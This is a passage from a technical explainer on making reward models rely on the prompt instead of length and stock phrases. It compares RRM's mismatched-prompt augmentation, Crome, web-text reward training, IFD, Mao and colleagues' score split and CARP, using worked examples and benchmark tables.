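Ordinary preference pairs often let a reward model pick the winner without using the prompt. One remedy is to add mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. Reward models trained this way rely less on length and stock phrases and usually score higher on benchmarks. There is less evidence that they get better at choosing between two relevant answers.

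### Two explanations for one preference

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to describe the problem. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. The two responses alone determine a context-free artifact A, such as a difference in length, bold text or opening phrase. An arrow runs from S to the preference label C. Another may run from A to C, but Liu and colleagues want a reward model in which it doesn't.

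In the notation used earlier, S corresponds roughly to the difference in match signal between the two responses, and A to the difference in response-only signal. Suppose the probability that the first response wins is

P(C = 1) = σ( β_S · S + β_A · A + α )

If A always equals S in the training data, weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1. The first model ignores the artifact and the second relies on it, but no amount of such data would distinguish them. This would happen in the ten-prompt example if all ten prompts asked for a detailed explanation, because the longer answer would always be the one that fits the request.

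Real datasets are less extreme, but their artifacts are hard to list, so a developer can't simply correct for each one. Liu and colleagues instead break the link between A and S by mixing prompts and responses from different examples.

### Building the mismatched examples

Here is a made-up dataset of three examples.

| Example | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
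| 1 | How long should I boil an egg? | 1⁺: Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. | 1⁻: About ten minutes. |
| 2 | Suggest a name for my bakery. | 2⁺: Rise and Shine. | 2⁻: The Bread Shop. |
| 3 | What causes the tides? | 3⁺: Mainly the moon's gravity, with some help from the sun's. | 3⁻: The moon. |

RRM (robust reward model) keeps the original preferences and adds two rules. A response written for the prompt beats one borrowed from another example, and two borrowed responses tie. For the egg prompt, the six responses form 15 pairs.

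| Pairs under prompt 1 | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1⁺ against 1⁻ | 1⁺ wins, as in the original data | 1 |
| 1⁺ against 2⁺, 2⁻, 3⁺ and 3⁻ | 1⁺ wins | 4 |
| 1⁻ against 2⁺, 2⁻, 3⁺ and 3⁻ | 1⁻ wins | 4 |
| 2⁺ against 2⁻, 3⁺ and 3⁻; 2⁻ against 3⁺ and 3⁻; 3⁺ against 3⁻ | Tie | 6 |

Doing the same for the other two prompts gives 45 comparisons: 3 original preferences, 24 new wins and 18 ties. In a large dataset, RRM shuffles the data twice to give each example the responses from two others. Each original pair therefore yields 14 new ones without extra labelling.

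In the new comparisons, "The Bread Shop" beats four borrowed responses under the bakery prompt and loses to both egg answers under the egg prompt and both tide answers under the tide prompt. Every other response also wins four and loses four, so no feature of the response alone can predict these labels.

In the ten-prompt dataset, the best gap for the "longer wins" rule falls from 1.39 points to 0.24 after adding the new wins, and to 0.13 after adding the ties as well. The gap doesn't reach zero because the original preferences are still in the dataset.

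### What the augmentation changed

Liu and colleagues used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. Their pairwise reward model reads the prompt with both responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. The target probability for a tie is 0.5.

They expected most of the new comparisons to be too easy to teach the model anything, so they ran the ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. This left 2.4 million training pairs in total. By that count, the ordinary model missed the target by 0.2 or more on roughly a third of the tested comparisons.

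On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.54 to 65.57 percent. Accuracy also rose on safety, from 78.54 to 83.90 percent, but fell on reasoning, from 94.58 to 90.62 percent, and on ordinary chat, from 97.77 to 96.51 percent.

The larger changes appeared in language models trained with the reward models' labels. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, the Gemma model wrote five responses, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and that pair was used for DPO training. The table also includes ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for length and quality. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

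| Reward model used for labels | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

ODIN corrects only for length, yet it achieves 78 percent of RRM's gain in length-controlled win rate and does slightly better on MT-Bench. Much of RRM's improvement therefore probably comes from removing length bias. But RRM's plain win rate was higher than the ordinary model's, while ODIN's was lower, which suggests that removing length bias doesn't explain all of the improvement.

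The ties made little difference. Removing them lowered both win rates by less than a point and raised the MT-Bench score. The wins over borrowed responses seem to account for most of the benefit, at least in this dataset.

RRM also helped when the reward model only chose among finished responses. When it chose from 64 responses, the length-controlled win rate was 62.82 percent, compared with 40.52 percent for the ordinary reward model. Without length control, the win rates were 63.03 percent for RRM and 57.62 percent for the ordinary model.

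In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data, then trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on that data. When they added the phrase at random to new candidate answers, RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. RRM did this without a list of suspicious phrases, which a method like ODIN would need.

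### Retraining RRM on other data

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It isn't fully independent, because most of the researchers, like Liu's team, work at Google DeepMind. Srivastava's team trained RRM on UltraFeedback alone as a baseline for their own method, using three language models and both pairwise and Bradley-Terry reward models.

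The first two rows of the table are Liu and colleagues' results, and the rest are from the retraining. Each cell gives RewardBench accuracy for the ordinary model, then for RRM.

| Language model and reward model | Average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, pairwise (original) | 80.6, 84.2 | 78.5, 83.9 | 94.6, 90.6 |
| Gemma 2B, pairwise (original) | 71.0, 72.3 | 72.7, 72.7 | 72.3, 70.1 |
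| Gemma 9B, pairwise | 81.2, 82.5 | 77.5, 74.7 | 85.9, 87.3 |
| Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1, 83.5 | 69.3, 73.1 | 91.2, 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2, 82.0 | 74.0, 75.3 | 88.7, 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7, 78.2 | 68.0, 72.4 | 79.4, 82.7 |
| Gemma 2B, pairwise | 53.8, 66.2 | 42.0, 47.6 | 46.7, 79.4 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5, 67.0 | 50.2, 50.1 | 79.3, 73.4 |

The average rose in all eight comparisons. The largest gain, 12.5 points, is weak evidence because the ordinary model in that row was barely above chance. The other gains range from 1.2 to 5.5 points. In the retraining results, the Gemma 9B rows are averages of three runs, while the Qwen and Gemma 2B rows are single runs.

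But RRM's mismatched examples did little to help models predict which of two relevant answers is preferred. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model's accuracy rose from 74.55 to 75.20 percent and the Bradley-Terry model's from 74.60 to 74.75. Length and format predict the winner in both the training and test pairs, so a model that stopped using them should have lost accuracy. Neither model did, so RRM may have replaced these shortcuts with something better.

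### Relevance without quality

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski swapped prompts and found that most reward models can reject an answer about tides as a reply to a question about eggs, even without training on mismatched pairs. A model trained on more such comparisons might become extremely good at detecting relevance without learning anything about which relevant answers are better.

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the original and augmented data removes the arrow from artifact to label. The ten-prompt dataset provides a counterexample. Suppose a scorer gives off-topic responses 0, short on-topic responses 10 and long on-topic responses 11.39. It gets all the new wins right by at least 10 points and scores both responses in every tie equally. Among the original pairs, it still favours the longer answer by 1.39, the same gap as before the augmentation. The new examples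 don't penalize this length bias, because the scorer applies it only to on-topic responses.

Trained models evidently don't behave quite like this, since RRM led to much shorter answers. The filter may explain why. It keeps the comparisons that the ordinary model gets wrong or is unsure about, which would include those where it scores a long, polished answer to some other prompt above a plain answer to the right one. To correct these mistakes, the model has to give less weight to polish or more to relevance. Giving less weight to polish also changes how it judges on-topic pairs.

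The pattern of gains on RewardBench fits a mixture of the two. Many of its difficult chat comparisons set a correct answer against a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. Training on mismatched pairs is close to direct practice for this task, so the 14-point gain there shows that the model detects subtle irrelevance better and gives polish less weight. It doesn't necessarily show that the model is better at judging which of two relevant answers is more accurate or useful.

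### Editing the qualities that should matter

Srivastava and colleagues address this gap with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For the egg question, it might change "ten for a firm one" to "forty for a firm one". The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and because both versions are on topic, it can't use relevance to tell which is better.

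Rewriting can introduce artifacts of its own. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example. Crome therefore pairs the two versions with an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, as it does with responses from the original dataset. If g is the score gap, the loss on a tie is

L_tie = −½ · [ log σ(g) + log σ(−g) ]

The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when either score is higher by 2. The extra length therefore helps under the original prompt but raises the loss under the unrelated one.

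With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pairwise version of Crome averaged 87.84 percent on RewardBench, against 82.54 for RRM. It scored 87.14 on safety, against RRM's 74.70, and 94.39 on reasoning, against 87.27. On reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text, Crome scored 72.71 percent, compared with 64.68 for RRM and 59.97 for the ordinary model.

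Some of this advantage could come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from the design of the examples. When a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting, Crome's RewardBench average fell to 85.15 percent, still 2.6 points above RRM. On difficult chat comparisons, where RRM had originally gained the most, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six pairings of language model and reward model. Its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was 74.02 percent, slightly below the ordinary model's.

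Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues compared rewrites alone with rewrites plus several kinds of tie, and every kind improved the average on both benchmarks. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench average. Ties made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content, while keeping the rejected answer's style, gave the best reWordBench score. Ties may matter less for RRM because its wins over borrowed responses already discourage reliance on artifacts, whereas Crome has no such comparisons.

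Crome needs several language-model calls for each original example, and its rewrites sometimes change more than the intended quality, while RRM needs only a shuffle and a longer training run.

### Web text without preference labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, drop the human preferences altogether. Their method, reward-based scaling, cuts a passage of web text in two and treats the first part as a prompt and the second as its response. In a batch of B passages, the true continuation y_i of each opening x_i should score higher than the continuations of all the others:

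L = (1/B) Σ_i (1/(B−1)) Σ_{j≠i} −log σ( r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y_j) )

A second term penalizes large scores of either sign, which keeps the scale from drifting.

Each continuation is preferred under its own opening and rejected under every other, so a scorer that sees only the response or only the prompt can't get the first term below 0.693. Any improvement has to come from judging whether the two match. But nothing in the data marks one continuation as better written or more accurate than another, so the method is a good test of how much a reward model can learn from relevance alone.

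Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages (about 7,000 passages) raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, although the training data had little to do with safety. These are the best values reached during training. The model still scored only 36.2 percent, compared with about 26 for untrained scoring heads and 74.7 for a model of the same size trained on curated preferences.

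The choice of wrong continuations had a large effect. The overall gain was 7.7 points when passages could be cut mid-sentence, but only 0.8 when cuts had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how hard the wrong continuations were to reject. The first procedure often put neighbouring passages from one document in the same batch, so the wrong continuations were on the right topic. The second discarded more text and mixed unrelated documents, whose continuations were easy to rule out. The comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because a mid-sentence cut also gives the model a grammatical clue about what should follow. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model learns little from topic alone.

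The new reward model also improved mathematics scores when used for reinforcement learning, but the control, the same reward model before any training on web text, did nearly as well. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 26.8 percent of problems in the MATH test before reinforcement learning and 42.0 percent after training with the new reward model. With the control it solved 39.9 percent, so only about two of the 15 points gained came from training the reward model. In the other three tests, the two reward models' results differed by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

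Training on web text may be more useful as preparation for training on human preferences. When Fan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on human preferences, the gain on RewardBench 2 was 10.4 points with the web-text stage and 6.5 without it.

### A direct test with image captions

Several of the same researchers later tested the objection about relevance directly in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They trained reward models to score image captions, with the image replacing most of the prompt. A wrong caption could be one written for another image or the right caption with a detail changed, such as a fence's color from red to blue.

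They first show what an ideal scorer learns from borrowed captions. If the wrong captions come from the dataset at large, the best score is

r(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / p(y) ) + c(x)

which measures how much more common the caption y is with image x than in general. Suppose that 75 percent of captions are accurate, whatever the image or topic. An accurate caption about horses then has 0.75 as a factor in both p(y | x) and p(y), and an inaccurate one has 0.25 in both. The factors cancel, so the two captions get the same score. With edited copies, the scorer compares an accurate and an inaccurate version of the same caption. If the original is the accurate one 75 percent of the time, the best gap between them is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10 in favour of accuracy.

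The cancellation depends on accuracy being unrelated to the image. This assumption is less plausible in mathematics, because a correct step is more likely to follow its own problem than another one. That may be why reward-based scaling helped most with mathematics.

The experimental results matched the theory. A model trained only on borrowed captions got 99 percent of its training comparisons right but scored 55.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, where the untrained model scored 56.3. A model trained mostly on edited captions scored 58.2 percent. The reward models for generated images showed the same pattern. Training on borrowed images gave 52.7 percent agreement with the benchmark's labels, slightly less than the 53.2 percent from always choosing the more common label, and training on edited images gave 56.0.

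This result doesn't transfer directly to RRM, which always keeps the original preferences. But it suggests that RRM must learn about quality mostly from those preferences, not from the borrowed responses.

Training on edited copies also has limits. Li and colleagues found that every scorer they tested ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93 percent of the time. Yet when reward models trained on edits chose the best of 16 real captions, the chosen captions mentioned nonexistent objects about as often as the language model's default output. Training on the language model's own captions and answers, with automatic checks to separate good from bad, reduced the share of captions with such errors by 5.1 percentage points. But it also lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench, another benchmark, from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. Both the gains and the losses depend on how closely the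 training comparisons resemble those the reward model later makes.

### When the rejected response is a bad answer

Half of RRM's new wins go to a response that annotators rejected. Liu and colleagues assume the response is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This seems fair for "About ten minutes". But if someone asks how to make a weapon and the rejected response explains it, RRM teaches the reward model to prefer the explanation to a harmless answer about eggs. The ties create a similar problem, because RRM treats a safe and an unsafe response as equally good under an unrelated prompt.

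Liu and colleagues acknowledge both risks, which applied to their own experiments because their training data included PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with about 27,000 pairs. Still, safety accuracy rose by more than a point in five of the eight comparisons above and hardly changed in two. It fell clearly only in the retrained pairwise Gemma 9B model, from 77.48 to 74.70 percent, with a standard deviation across runs of about one point. The assumption doesn't seem to reduce safety accuracy in general, though an average could hide failures on the requests where it is most wrong.

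The same assumption could harm reasoning, where a rejected solution is often incorrect. Reasoning accuracy fell in both of Liu and colleagues' experiments, and they suggest that context-free artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. Their data could also explain the drop, since it included about 162,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. In the retraining on UltraFeedback alone, reasoning improved in five of six comparisons. Testing a version of RRM without the four wins for each rejected response would help show whether the assumption lowers reasoning accuracy, but their ablation removed only the ties.

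The ties may also discard useful information. An arithmetic error or a garbled sentence is a fault whatever the prompt, and a reward model trained to treat all off-topic responses as equal gets less signal for detecting such faults. For future work, Liu and colleagues propose using a safety model to discard comparisons with an unsafe winner, and having a language model check the new labels against rules on safety, style and factuality that apply to every prompt. The second check could correct the ties as well as the wins.

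## Can the prompt-dependent part of a score be isolated?

Adding mismatched examples pushes a reward model to use the prompt, but the model still outputs a single score that combines how well the response fits the prompt with qualities of the response alone. Four methods try to measure the fit separately. Instruction-following difficulty, CARP and FLIP all measure how strongly a response points to its own prompt. This works well for catching irrelevant responses but gives little information about which of two relevant responses is better. The fourth method, by Mao and colleagues, takes the difference between a trained reward model's scores for two responses and splits it into a prompt-dependent part and a response-only part. This method keeps what the model learned from human preferences, but the split depends heavily on an assumption about which prompts a response could belong to.

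### Predicting a response with and without its prompt

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) began as a way to choose data for instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to answer requests by imitating example responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, run a language model over the same response twice, once after its prompt and once alone. Each time they compute the average loss per token:

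s(y | x) = −(1/N) Σ log p( yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ )

s(y) = −(1/N) Σ log p( yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ )

IFD(x, y) = s(y | x) / s(y)

N is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by s(y) partly corrects for responses that are hard to predict whatever the prompt. Here are three made-up cases.

| Response | Loss alone | Loss after the prompt | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific answer to the prompt | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
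| A stock reply that would suit any prompt | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| An answer to some other prompt | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

In the first row, the prompt raises the typical probability of a token from 0.14 to 0.30. In the last row, the prompt makes the response slightly harder to predict. Li and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign that the prompt and response don't belong together.

The difference s(y) − s(y | x) is log( p(y | x) / p(y) ) divided by the number of tokens. Apart from that division, it is the quantity that an ideal scorer learns from borrowed captions in the image-caption study described earlier. Like that quantity, it can be high for a wrong response. For example, "The capital of France is Lyon" is wrong, but it is much easier to predict after a question about the capital of France than without one.

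For data selection, Li and colleagues discard examples that score above 1 and keep the highest-scoring of the rest, reasoning that a model has most to learn where the prompt currently helps it least. They first train the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the top 5 percent of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written examples, did better than one trained on the whole set. Human judges compared the two models on 100 prompts and preferred the one trained on the selection 49 times and the other 26 times. Training on low-scoring examples gave worse results than training on randomly chosen ones.

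The benchmark results are more mixed. The average over four tests rose from 50.2 to 52.1, but all of the gain came from ARC, a set of science questions, where the score rose by 11.3 points. The MMLU score fell from 41.7 to 36.5.

A high score is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues take it as a sign of a demanding instruction, while *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) takes it as a sign of an ambiguous or unhelpful one. Both can be true, as the stock reply in the table shows. Its score of 0.96 would put it near the top of the selection, although the example contains little worth learning.

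The same ambiguity affects a check by Lee and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite weak prompts. The mean IFD rose from 0.642 to 0.682 after rewriting, which they take as evidence that the rewritten tasks were no easier. The increase could also mean the new prompts were less informative about their responses.

Researchers also compute the score in different ways. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities, which are exponentials of the losses, instead of the losses themselves. Suppose the prompt lowers one response's loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and another's from 1.0 to 0.5. The first example looks harder by the loss ratios, which are 0.75 and 0.50, but the second looks harder by the perplexity ratios, which are 0.37 and 0.61. The two versions agree only on whether an example scores above or below 1, so 1 is the safest cutoff. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which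 selects training data for writing Verilog, a hardware-design language, discards every example at or above 1.

### Splitting the gap between two scores

Mao and colleagues start from a reward model instead of a language model's predictions. They split the difference between its scores for two responses:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

The prompt-free gap, Δr₂, is the same under every prompt. The prompt-related gap, Δr₁, corresponds to the difference in match signal.

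Averaging each response's score over many prompts can fail to isolate the prompt-free part. In an example from Mao and colleagues, y₁ scores 1,000,000 and y₂ scores 0 under 0.1 percent of prompts. Under all the others, y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1. The averages are 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, so y₁ looks far better although y₂ scores higher under 99.9 percent of prompts.

The trouble in this example comes from one very large gap on a few rare prompts, not from the arbitrary offset of each prompt, which they blame. Offsets make scores under different prompts incomparable, which is a real problem when the scores of two responses are averaged over different sets of prompts. Here the prompts are the same for both responses, so any offset would cancel.

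Averaging preference probabilities limits the damage, because no prompt can contribute more than 1. In the example, the average probability that y₁ beats y₂ is only 0.27. Mao and colleagues therefore choose the prompt-free gap so that, once it is subtracted, the remaining preference averages to one half:

E[ σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂) ) ] = ½

The average runs over the prompts that could have led to these two responses. The prompt-related part should favour neither response when the prompt is unknown. In the example above, the prompt-free gap is −0.998, which puts y₂ ahead by about one point, the same lead it has under nearly every prompt.

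Mao and colleagues take the condition from information theory. They treat each part of the gap as a source of random preference labels, and require that labels from the prompt-related part contain no information about the preference that remains when the prompt is unknown. This requirement alone has a useless solution, which is to make the prompt-related gap infinitely positive and the prompt-free gap infinitely negative. Both sets of labels are then constant, so neither contains any information about the other. To rule this out, they also make the prompt-related labels as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset, which happens when they average one half.

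A binary search can find the prompt-free gap. Suppose the gap is 3 under a pair's own prompt and −1 under every other prompt, with half the weight on each case. A trial value of 0 gives an average preference of 0.61, so 0 is too low. A value of 4 gives 0.14, so 4 is too high. A value of 2 gives 0.39, so it is also too high, and the search closes in on 1, where the average is exactly one half. There is always a single answer because the average falls steadily as the trial value rises. The method needs scores for the same responses under more prompts, but it doesn't need a second reward model.

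### How much weight should the other prompts get?

The harder step is deciding how likely each prompt is, given the two responses. Mao and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(x | y₁, y₂) ∝ P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x)

One method samples prompts from the dataset and weights each one by the probability that it would have produced both responses. If the language model that wrote the responses is available, this probability can be computed token by token. Otherwise, the pair's own prompt gets a fixed weight p, and the other sampled prompts share the remaining weight equally.

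The weight makes a large difference. The table uses the same pair as before, with a gap of 3 under its own prompt and −1 under the others.

| Weight on the pair's own prompt | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap under its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but the prompt's share of the preference ranges from zero to more than 100%. Mao and colleagues describe the last row as a pessimistic estimate. With no other prompt to compare against, the method cannot detect whether the preference depends on the prompt, so it counts all of it as prompt-free.

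Exact probabilities would usually give a result very close to that last row. If a prompt lowers the loss by 0.8 per token, as in the first IFD example, a 100-token response is e⁸⁰ times as probable after its prompt as it is alone, so an unrelated prompt would get practically no weight. The fixed weight p is convenient for datasets of unknown origin, but the method also needs p to be well below 1 to find any prompt-related part.

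### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on and when. At each step, the algorithm

1. samples preference pairs and computes the prompt-free gap, preferred minus rejected, for each;
2. trains on the pairs whose gap is below a threshold and returns the others to the dataset for later;
3. sorts the sampled gaps into a low and a high cluster, and moves the threshold towards the boundary between them.

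"Small" here includes negative values. A strongly negative gap means the response-only signal is higher for the answer that people rejected, so training on that pair corrects it. A large positive gap means the model already ranks the pair correctly without the prompt, and more training on it would only reinforce ranking without the prompt. In the ten-prompt example, a model that had begun to score long answers higher would train first on the two prompts that ask for one sentence. Each pair can return to the dataset only a limited number of times, so the algorithm doesn't keep reusing the same pairs.

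This rule produced the 5.2-point gain in the small Llama model's RewardBench average on the length-biased dataset. Its score rose from 78.0 to 86.8 percent on ordinary chat and from 36.4 to 45.1 percent on safety. On difficult chat comparisons, which should benefit most from closer attention to the prompt, its score rose only from 29.8 to 31.1 percent.

The rule also recovered nearly all of the accuracy that the model lost when its training data included reversed pairs with added length instructions. Much of the recovery was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.5 to 46.7 percent. But Mao and colleagues explain that the rule favours the original pairs because the reversed ones are easier to learn. The model may therefore have recovered by training less on the reversed pairs, without learning to obey the length instructions. Testing it on held-out pairs with length instructions could show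 whether it learned to obey them, which RewardBench can't show.

In the standard experiments, they trained reward models on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and compared the rule with plain Bradley-Terry training and with RRM. For the tests of language models, they trained the reward models on SHP, the public preference dataset they had used to build the two artificial ones. All figures are averages of three runs.

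| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Small gap first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RewardBench, Mistral 7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, length-controlled | 30.5 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32, length-controlled | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32, plain win rate | 45.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| MT-Bench after DPO, second turn | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

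The gains over ordinary training are large and appear in every row. The lead over RRM after DPO is only 1.1 points, about the size of the variation between runs, but it is clearer elsewhere. For the Llama model, safety rose from 67 to 81 percent and reasoning from 78 to 89.

Mao and colleagues mention the simpler idea of training first on pairs with a small *total* gap, and note that others have used similar methods for language models, but neither of their two baselines uses this rule. It is identical to their own rule when the pair's own prompt has a weight of 1, so with a high weight the two would choose nearly the same pairs. Some or all of the benefit may come from concentrating on pairs that are hard for the model.

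The rule can still help when the split is wrong. Mao and colleagues simulated a reward that multiplies a prompt-related part by response length, which violates their assumption that the parts add. Most pairs in which the shorter response won still had lower prompt-free gaps, so the rule would have trained on them first. However, Mao and colleagues warn against using the prompt-related part directly as a score because its values may be inaccurate. They also leave out DPO's implicit rewards, which can be very unstable when a response is paired with the wrong prompt.

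### Recovering the prompt's embedding from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the match between prompt and response without using a reward model. Their two-stage method, CARP, assumes a response that does what the prompt asks should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt was about.

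The first stage trains a decoder. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts and added three model-written responses to each existing one. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes text by a small number of active features, reduces each response to its 192 strongest features. A linear layer then tries to predict the prompt's embedding from them. The squared error is the Semantic Alignment Score:

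s(x, y) = ‖ L·u(y) + b − e(x) ‖²

Here u(y) is the list of features, e(x) is the prompt's embedding, and L and b are learned. A *lower* score means a better match. The four responses to each prompt share its subject but differ in style, so style is of little use to the decoder.

In the second stage, the decoder stays fixed and its errors enter the reward model's loss:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] )

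Suppose the reward gap is 0.9. In ordinary training, the gradient on the pair has size 0.29. If the preferred response matches the prompt better and the added term is −1, the gradient grows to 0.52. If the preferred response matches worse and the term is +1, the gradient shrinks to 0.13. Training therefore puts more weight on labels that the decoder agrees with.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each preferred answer to be longer or more flattering while keeping its content. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for a decoder trained on one response per prompt. Training on four times as many prompts, still with one response each, raised the lower figure only to 83.3 percent, so adding responses per prompt helped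 more than adding prompts.

This is weaker evidence of prompt use than it seems. Both kinds of rewrite add text, so a rule that ignores the prompt and always picks the shorter answer would probably do very well too. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the decoder's error and length, but they pooled responses to different prompts, which could hide a preference for short answers within each prompt.

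When the decoder compared preferred with rejected answers, it was right 48.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a good sign that the score doesn't just copy human preferences and so can complement them. A less favorable reading is that the decoder measures little besides whether an answer is on topic, and both answers to a prompt usually are. Replacing the sparse features with ordinary response embeddings raised accuracy on preferred versus rejected answers to 60.0 percent but lowered accuracy on the comparison with rewrites to 74.7 percent, so the features that filter out style also seem to discard something annotators care about.

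### What the decoder adds to a reward model

Even so, adding the decoder's error to the loss improved RewardBench accuracy. Lu and colleagues trained Gemma reward models on 70,000 pairs and retrained RRM on the same data.

| Model and category | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, weighted average | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 |
| Gemma 9B, ordinary chat | 96.37 | 97.21 | 94.69 |
| Gemma 9B, difficult chat | 63.37 | 67.98 | 68.86 |
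| Gemma 9B, safety | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 |
| Gemma 9B, reasoning | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 |
| Gemma 2B, weighted average | 72.46 | 75.51 | 74.54 |

In the larger model, CARP beats RRM mainly because it loses less on safety, while in the smaller model RRM has the higher weighted average. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing RewardBench results, which probably inflates CARP's scores a little. When the 9-billion-parameter model was used to choose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3 to 49.9 percent and left the plain win rate unchanged at 41.0 percent.

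A test with rewritten answers gives more direct evidence about relevance. It compared two long rewrites, one on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0 percent of the time, and the CARP model did so 64.2 percent of the time.

For the larger model, k is 64,000, which suggests a different explanation for some of these results. In one published example, a plain answer about tacos has an error of 0.7713 and its flattering rewrite has an error of 0.7767. Multiplied by k, that difference of 0.0054 becomes about 346 points, while a reward gap is typically a few points. With an added term this large, a pair keeps its full gradient when the decoder agrees with the annotator, however large the reward gap becomes, and loses nearly all of it when they disagree. Unless most differences in the training data are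 far smaller, CARP works more like a filter than a gentle adjustment to the gradients, keeping the pairs on which the decoder and the annotator agree.

### When a refusal looks off-topic

If someone asks how to make a weapon, a good response may be "I can't help with that." The same refusal would suit thousands of harmful requests, so the decoder can't reconstruct this request from it, and the error is large. Instructions for making the weapon would let the decoder reconstruct the request almost perfectly, so the match score favours the dangerous answer.

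Lu and colleagues deal with this by switching the term off whenever the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold, which leaves the pair with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their threshold of 0.005 switches the term off for about 7 percent of the training pairs.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on safety was 65.7 percent with a threshold of 1, which is high enough to have little or no effect. The chosen threshold raised it to 79.1 percent, recovering most of the loss but still falling short of the 83.2 percent from ordinary training. The rule also can't detect refusals directly. It treats a large disagreement between the decoder and the annotator as a sign of a safety case, when it might be a labelling mistake, and a refusal with a smaller disagreement still loses its influence on training.

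### Guessing the instruction

FLIP also works backwards from the response, but it reconstructs the prompt in words. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, show a language model only the response and ask it to infer the single instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one, measured by F1:

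F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the real prompt + words in the inferred prompt)

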